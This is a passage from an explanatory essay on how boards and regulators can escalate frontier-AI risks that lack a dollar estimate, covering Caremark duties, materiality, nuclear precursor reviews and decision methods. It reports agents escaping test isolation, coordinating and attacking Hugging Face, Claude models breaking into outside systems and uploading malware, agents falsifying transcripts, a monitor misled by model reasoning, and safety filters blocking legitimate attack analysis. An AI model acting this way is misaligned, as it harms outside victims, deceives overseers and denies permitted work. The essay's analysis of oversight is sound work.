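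The panel rated most categories as uncertain on both counts, and by the end it had become more sceptical that most of them were feasible. It favoured voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI the least promising. The panel thought Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest focusing on steps that don't need the federal government, such as legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

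These results are not evidence that audits or binding standards fail to reduce risk. The panel may have rated a measure poorly because it expected Congress to reject it, and its opinions date from early 2025, before SB 53, the 2026 incidents and all the bills above. The panel could still be right about Congress, since none of those bills has passed. The preference for disclosure is more useful here, because people need an incentive to report a danger that no formal threshold covers.

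### Directors and "mission critical" risks

Company directors have a separate legal duty to oversee the business. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who fail in this duty. *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces the duty to a 1996 case called *Caremark*. Directors can be liable if they never set up a reasonable system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings.

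Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no formal system for monitoring safety and that managers did not regularly raise safety issues with it. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed their claim against the directors to proceed. MoFo reads the decision to mean that general discussions of risk and occasional updates from managers may not be enough when a risk is "mission critical". The judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

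The duty does not depend on a dollar figure. A developer whose whole business is advanced AI would find it hard to argue that the safety of its models is not mission critical, so its board probably needs regular safety reports even if staff can't estimate the probability of harm. The case for treating AI safety as mission critical is much weaker for a bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions.

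But the duty is mostly about process. Directors who receive the reports, ask questions and then approve a dangerous release in good faith are unlikely to be held liable under *Caremark*. The claim belongs to the company and its shareholders, not to outsiders harmed by its products. Shareholders usually sue after a disaster, so the duty helps the public only if the fear of a lawsuit makes boards pay attention beforehand.

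### Does materiality require a number?

US securities law also requires companies to tell investors about some risks, usually if the information is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important. The Court added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company.

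That resembles an expected loss, but the Court has refused to require statistical evidence. Matrixx, which sold a cold remedy, received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be material. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court unanimously rejected that argument because reasonable investors, like doctors and regulators, act on other kinds of evidence. A board therefore can't treat a risk as immaterial simply because staff have no number for it.

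The test still measures what matters to investors. If the company in the release case is worth $10 billion and p is 0.1%, the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 million, or 0.1% of the company's value. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether investors would care. The other $90 billion of harm counts only if it affects the share price. Companies also don't always have to disclose material risks, and a company that discloses them fully can still release the model.

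### Testing the triggers on a blank register entry

The head of research in the earlier example privately estimated p at about half a percent but left the register blank, so the risk did not trigger review under the company's dollar threshold.

| Trigger | How it could catch the risk | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm, as in SB 53 | The developer has to assess severe harm without pricing its probability | Damage spread over many incidents, and models below the computing limit |
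| Capability threshold | A test shows that the model gives attackers real help | Abilities that nobody tests for or that the model conceals |
| Incident report | A precursor reveals the danger | A catastrophe without an earlier warning |
| Approval before release | The company has to produce evidence of safety | Harm from use inside the company, if the rule covers only release |
| Court order for imminent risk | The government already has strong evidence | Most unlikely risks before release |
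| Directors' duty | The board needs a reporting system for mission-critical risks | A board that hears the warning and accepts the risk |
| Materiality | Investors would consider the danger important | Harm to outsiders that barely affects the share price |

A capability threshold would probably trigger a review of this risk soonest. The head of research can refuse to sign a probability estimate but has less reason to withhold a test result, and that result can start a review before anyone agrees on what it implies. Someone outside the company should have a say in the tests because the developer has a billion dollars at stake in the outcome.

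If the tests don't cover a danger, an employee who speaks up may be the best chance of triggering review. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report that concern to the state's Attorney General without giving a probability or a dollar estimate. Vague unease might not meet the standard, but physical evidence like Boisjoly's probably would, even without a number.

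## Writing an escalation rule and choosing a method

An oversight body can keep its dollar threshold and still hear about the risk that the head of research left without a dollar figure, if it adds another way to escalate risks. The procedure below has six steps, from entering the risk in the register to recording the decision. No organisation seems to use the whole procedure, but regulators and AI companies already use several parts of it.

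### Two routes to the board

First, staff who have no defensible probability for a risk write "not estimated" in the register, never zero, along with their name and what they would need to make an estimate. A spreadsheet total leaves out any cell without a number, so whoever adds up the register has to include the missing estimates in the reported total. "$300 million" should read "$300 million, plus one risk not estimated".

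The second step is a rule with two routes. On the dollar route, staff escalate a risk if its expected loss exceeds the threshold, counting harm to everyone. On the evidence route, they escalate it if somebody can write down a path from the AI system to severe harm and give evidence that each step is possible. No estimate of the path's likelihood is needed. The board defines severe harm in advance, and could borrow California's figures of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. A risk that meets the evidence test is escalated even if its dollar estimate is low, because otherwise a manager could keep it from the board by estimating the loss at $10 million.

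For the release case, the evidence might look like this.

| Step | Evidence that would count | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to use the model for mass harm | A past attempt, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult's work on biological weapons before its 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo | "Bad actors exist" |
| The model gives them help they could not get elsewhere | Novices complete a difficult step more often with the model than with a search engine | A high score in a biology exam |
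| They turn that help into a working attack | A specialist reviews the help and finds no remaining obstacle that would defeat a small group | A prediction that later models will fill the gaps |
| Nobody stops them in time | A drill in which the company's monitoring missed a staged attempt | General distrust of the police |

The UK's 2019 rules set a precedent by allowing attacks to be included based on evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability, without a probability. The blackened grease that Roger Boisjoly found in the space shuttle's booster joints before the Challenger disaster would also have counted as evidence.

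### What the 2026 incidents would have told a board

Precursors are good evidence for this route because something that has happened is plainly possible. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

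OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems, then found a fourth in runs that the first search had missed. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model uploaded malicious software to the public library that most Python programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After re-running parts of them with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and misread signs that their targets were real. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious.

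The direct dollar losses would have shown almost none of this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, reports no tampering with public models, and gives no figure for losses. The computing power for OpenAI's investigation was probably worth about $7 million, according to experts interviewed in Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), and OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. That request doesn't measure the damage, but even $100 million is only half the release case's threshold.

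The full cost to OpenAI may well have been higher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. But a board could have counted that cost only after the attack, and the earlier warning signs had almost no dollar value. OpenAI says in its technical report that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity crashed a server on 4 July. Staff rebuilt it, but the leaders handling the incident did not grasp the messages' significance, and testing resumed on 7 July. The intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later.

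An employee could have used those signs to support the early steps of a path in which agents escape a test, cooperate and take over outside computers. Evidence for the last step comes from attacks by humans, such as NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017. The White House estimated its damage at more than $10 billion. This evidence doesn't establish how likely the path is, and the 2026 agents were trying to get a test score, not cause damage on that scale. The important alerts are also much easier to pick out now than they were in June.

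### How nuclear regulators rank near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has reviewed precursors systematically since 1979, on the recommendation of the Lewis group, which had criticised the Reactor Safety Study. For each event, NRC staff calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In the earlier example, cooling fails 0.11% of the time after a pipe bursts, so a burst pipe would be a significant precursor even if the pumps worked and nobody was hurt.

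AI developers have no model that would give them such a probability, but they can list which barriers failed and which held. At OpenAI, the isolation between agents failed first, then the block on internet access, then the handling of the alerts. Hugging Face's own detection found the intrusion before OpenAI did. A director can see from that list how much depended on the victim.

### Who may use the evidence route, and who must answer

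The third step is to decide who may submit a path, how quickly the board must answer and who pays for the follow-up. Outside evaluators and anyone who works on the system should be able to submit one. The submission goes straight to the secretary of the board committee. Managers can attach a reply but can't hold the submission back the way Marshall's managers held back the O-ring argument.

Ten working days is a reasonable limit for a first answer, which should always come before the release. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of an AI system's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The board's first answer can therefore be provisional. It can close the matter with reasons, pay for more evidence, or attach a condition to the release. If the board misses its deadline, the release waits until the board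 votes, so that directors can't dismiss a warning by ignoring it.

An attack in progress needs a much faster rule. Under the changes in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. OpenAI is also writing escalation triggers based on the severity of a model's behaviour, such as an attempt to get round a boundary, and specifying who can stop a test. Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, advises boards to rehearse such triggers in exercises.

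The board should pay for better estimates from its own budget. If teams had to pay, a team with a warning to raise would have a reason to keep quiet, and a product team would have a reason to hire the least demanding reviewer. Even an unpaid reviewer may feel some pressure. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement calls while drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. A board can reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewer itself and agreeing beforehand what the company may cut from the published report.

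### Matching the method to what is missing

The fourth step is to find the break-even probability, at which the decision would change, and ask whether anyone has a reason to think the true value lies on the other side of it. If every serious estimate falls on the same side, the board can decide without another study.

Evidence can be worth a great deal when the estimates fall on both sides of a decision threshold. Suppose p is either 0.00625% or 1.6%, the ends of the staff's range, and the board gives the higher value a 10% chance. Choosing between A and B, the board would pick A and release now. A test that revealed the true value would let it switch to B if p were 1.6%, in which case B is worth $1,080 million more. The board should therefore be willing to pay up to 10% of that, or $108 million, for the test.

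The fifth step is to choose a method according to what the board lacks.

| What the board has | Method | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Sound data on probabilities and losses | Expected loss | Outages, payment fraud |
| A model that people accept, with disputed inputs | RDM | Misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks |
| A central estimate of unknown error, and a clear requirement | Info-gap analysis | The failure rate of a new safeguard |
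| No agreed model | Scenarios and capability-based planning | Loss of control |

A single release may need two of these, because staff can model cyberattacks much better than loss of control.

Farber describes another option, α-maxmin, for decision-makers who can agree only on a plausible best case and a plausible worst case. They choose a weight α between 0 and 1 to express their pessimism, and score each option as

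score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

With p between 0.00625% and 1.6%, option A scores highest if α is below about 15%, B if α is between 15% and 34%, and D, the version with a halt, if α is above 34%. Farber likes the method because politicians and the public can understand the questions it involves. Its drawback is that the result depends entirely on the two extremes, so whoever decides what counts as "plausible" has a lot of influence over it.

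Farber doubts that any one method will be best for every situation and wants agencies to explain which they used and why. A board should also choose its method before anyone has seen the results. Otherwise, staff can run every method and usually find one that supports the option they already prefer, as the release case shows.

### Why the methods disagree about the release

The next table collects the results for the three options that involve a release, with L at $100 billion except in the RDM row.

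| Method | A: release now | B: add safeguards | D: safeguards and a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the best guess, p = 0.1% | $900 million | $780 million | $698 million |
| Expected value at the mean, p = 0.57% | $430 million | $686 million | $689 million |
| RDM: futures passed, out of 12 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Info-gap robustness if the board requires $500 million | 4 | 14 | 99 |
| Info-gap robustness if the board requires $800 million | 1 | Fails | Fails |

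Option A is best in the first and last rows. In the other three, the options with safeguards do better, and B beats A even if D is unavailable.

At the best guess, the safeguards cost $200 million and save only $80 million in expected loss, so they look like a bad purchase. But wrongly rejecting them could lose far more than wrongly buying them. If the risk is negligible, B earns $200 million less than A. If p is 1%, ten times the guess, B is worth $600 million more than A, and the gap keeps growing as p rises. RDM and info-gap analysis can reflect this asymmetry, which a calculation at one value of p cannot.

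The disagreement is mostly about how far to trust the 0.1% figure, not about the use of expected loss. Expected loss also favours safeguards at 0.57%, the mean of the staff's four-step estimate if the errors go together. At 0.185%, the mean if the errors are unrelated, it still favours A, by about $52 million. A board should release now if it is confident that the true figure is no more than two and a half times 0.1%, and pay for safeguards otherwise.

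The $800 million row has a different explanation, which is that a company insisting on that much has ruled out safeguards before the analysis starts. Below $750 million, info-gap analysis favours B over A.

### Recording the decision and when to reopen it

In the sixth step, the board decides and records in its minutes the option it chose, the range of p and L it considered, the method it used and any dissent. The expert who put p at 5% should write down the reason and what evidence would change their mind, so that the board can later check who was right about the evidence, even if the catastrophe never happens.

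The minutes also list the events that will reopen the decision. Mengesha and colleagues recommend agreeing on such signposts in advance. For the release case, they could include the appearance of a precursor, a test in which the model helps novices more than before, a rival's release of a similar model, and a fixed date in case none of these occurs. Closed incidents also need signposts for reopening them. Anthropic reached its more worrying explanation only because it kept investigating after it had published a milder one.

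*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers also sign a statement of what they understand about a release, with a register of what they do not understand and whether that matters. The researchers tried the idea on an imaginary robotics company but have not yet tested it on real decision-makers. A board could start with a simpler version, in which each director names one thing they don't understand and says whether it could change their vote.

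### Too many alarms

Most submissions on the evidence route will come to nothing, as is normal in the nuclear programme. Plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, and staff screened out 141 of them at the first pass, according to Hunter's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that only 262 of the 63,005 events reviewed for 1969 to 2005, or 0.42%, had more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. Three of those had more than a one-in-ten chance. A programme can handle that many unproductive submissions if the first screening takes little work.

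AI companies have far more to screen. After its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe. People could not have read that many, but an AI reviewer can be misled. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the Python incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A board should not let anyone close a submission based on an AI system's own account of what it did.

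Human reviewers also make mistakes when flags pile up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissal. On a board's evidence route, a growing backlog and dismissals without written reasons are signs of the same problem. An auditor can check for it by re-examining a random sample of closed submissions each year.

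### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Suppose someone claims that a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing $10²¹ of harm, roughly nine million years of the world's economic output. The expected loss is $1 billion, five times the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a huge reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough that its expected value exceeds the value of the wallet.

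The dollar route is more vulnerable to this trick than the evidence route because it multiplies the stakes by the probability. On the evidence route, the harm only has to pass a fixed threshold, so a scenario that ends all life gets no more weight than one that kills 60 people, and its author still has to support every step.

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a cutoff, but small risks add up. If a regulator ignored any risk below 0.001%, it would ignore each of 1,000 releases that carried a 0.0005% chance of catastrophe, although together they carry a chance of about 0.5%. The regulator would have to apply the cutoff to the combined risk of all the releases. A cap on L also blocks the mugger's argument, but then the answer depends on the cap, as Weitzman found. Other philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, defend following the expected value even in cases like the mugger's,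 partly because under the alternatives a tiny difference in probability can change the decision.

A board does not have to settle that argument. It can ask whether the evidence supports the opposite story equally well, for example that shelving the model would doom humanity by depriving it of a future cure. If it does, the board has no reason to act on either story. A trial in which novices got real help from the model passes this check because it is evidence of danger and not of a cure. Directors should also be careful about dismissing ordinary unlikely risks as muggings, since a 0.1% chance can deserve attention even when the stakes are not astronomical.

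### Gaming and delay

People will also use the rule for their own ends. A team might submit a path to hold up a rival team's product, or submit dozens so that nobody can blame it later. Managers who want to avoid escalation may lower their dollar estimates to stay under the threshold. An auditor can spot this if the register has many entries between $180 million and $200 million and hardly any just above. Publishing the number of submissions from each department would help directors notice teams that misuse the process, as long as employees' names stay confidential.

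Delay also does harm, because people go without a useful product. Safeguards can do similar harm. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Its staff had to switch to a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. A board that hears only about the dangers of a release will miss these harms, so each review should include a short statement of who loses if the product is late or restricted.

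### What the evidence route would cost

Suppose the board pays for 40 reviews a year at $0.5 million each, or $20 million a year. That price is plausible for a short outside review, since METR's took three people six days on site and about $400,000 in free computing credits. Over 30 years the reviews would cost $600 million, the same amount the company gains by choosing B over A once if p is 1%. The route would pay for itself if one of those 1,200 reviews led to an improvement of that size.

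Delay could easily cost more than the reviews themselves. If the $1 billion gain from releasing now arrives evenly over two years, and the company never recovers lost time, each week of waiting costs about $10 million. If four of the 40 reviews each hold up such a release for two weeks, the delays add $77 million a year. To break even, the route then has to produce a $600 million improvement about every six years. Needless caution also costs money, because the company loses $120 million in expected value each time a review leads the board to choose B when p is really 0.1%. A board that wants to keep the route affordable should therefore worry more about how long reviews take than about reviewers' fees, and should start reviews well before the planned release date.

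### When a strict numerical rule is better

Using a dollar threshold alone has advantages. Staff can apply it in minutes, two people with the same figures will reach the same answer, and a persuasive story isn't enough to put a risk on the agenda. It also encourages people to find data, which an engineer has less reason to do if a written path to harm is enough to get a hearing.

The strict rule is the better choice when the company has a long record of similar events, the losses are limited and fall mostly on the company, and it can recover from them. Payment fraud and short outages fit that description, and so do most of the risks at a bank that uses AI to answer customers' questions. A board can name these categories as the ones the strict rule covers and keep the evidence route for severe harm to the public.

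Ten years is too short to test the evidence route by its results, though a defender of the strict rule might suggest scrapping it if it had produced no large improvement by then. Even if one review in 1,200 leads to a $600 million improvement, a board that holds 40 reviews a year has a 72% chance of seeing no such improvement in a decade. The board would learn more from asking how often reviews uncovered a real flaw or changed a safeguard.

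The strict rule is also better if the board lacks the time or expertise to answer submissions. An employee who has sent a warning through the evidence route will reasonably assume that somebody is dealing with it, and may not try the regulator or anyone else.
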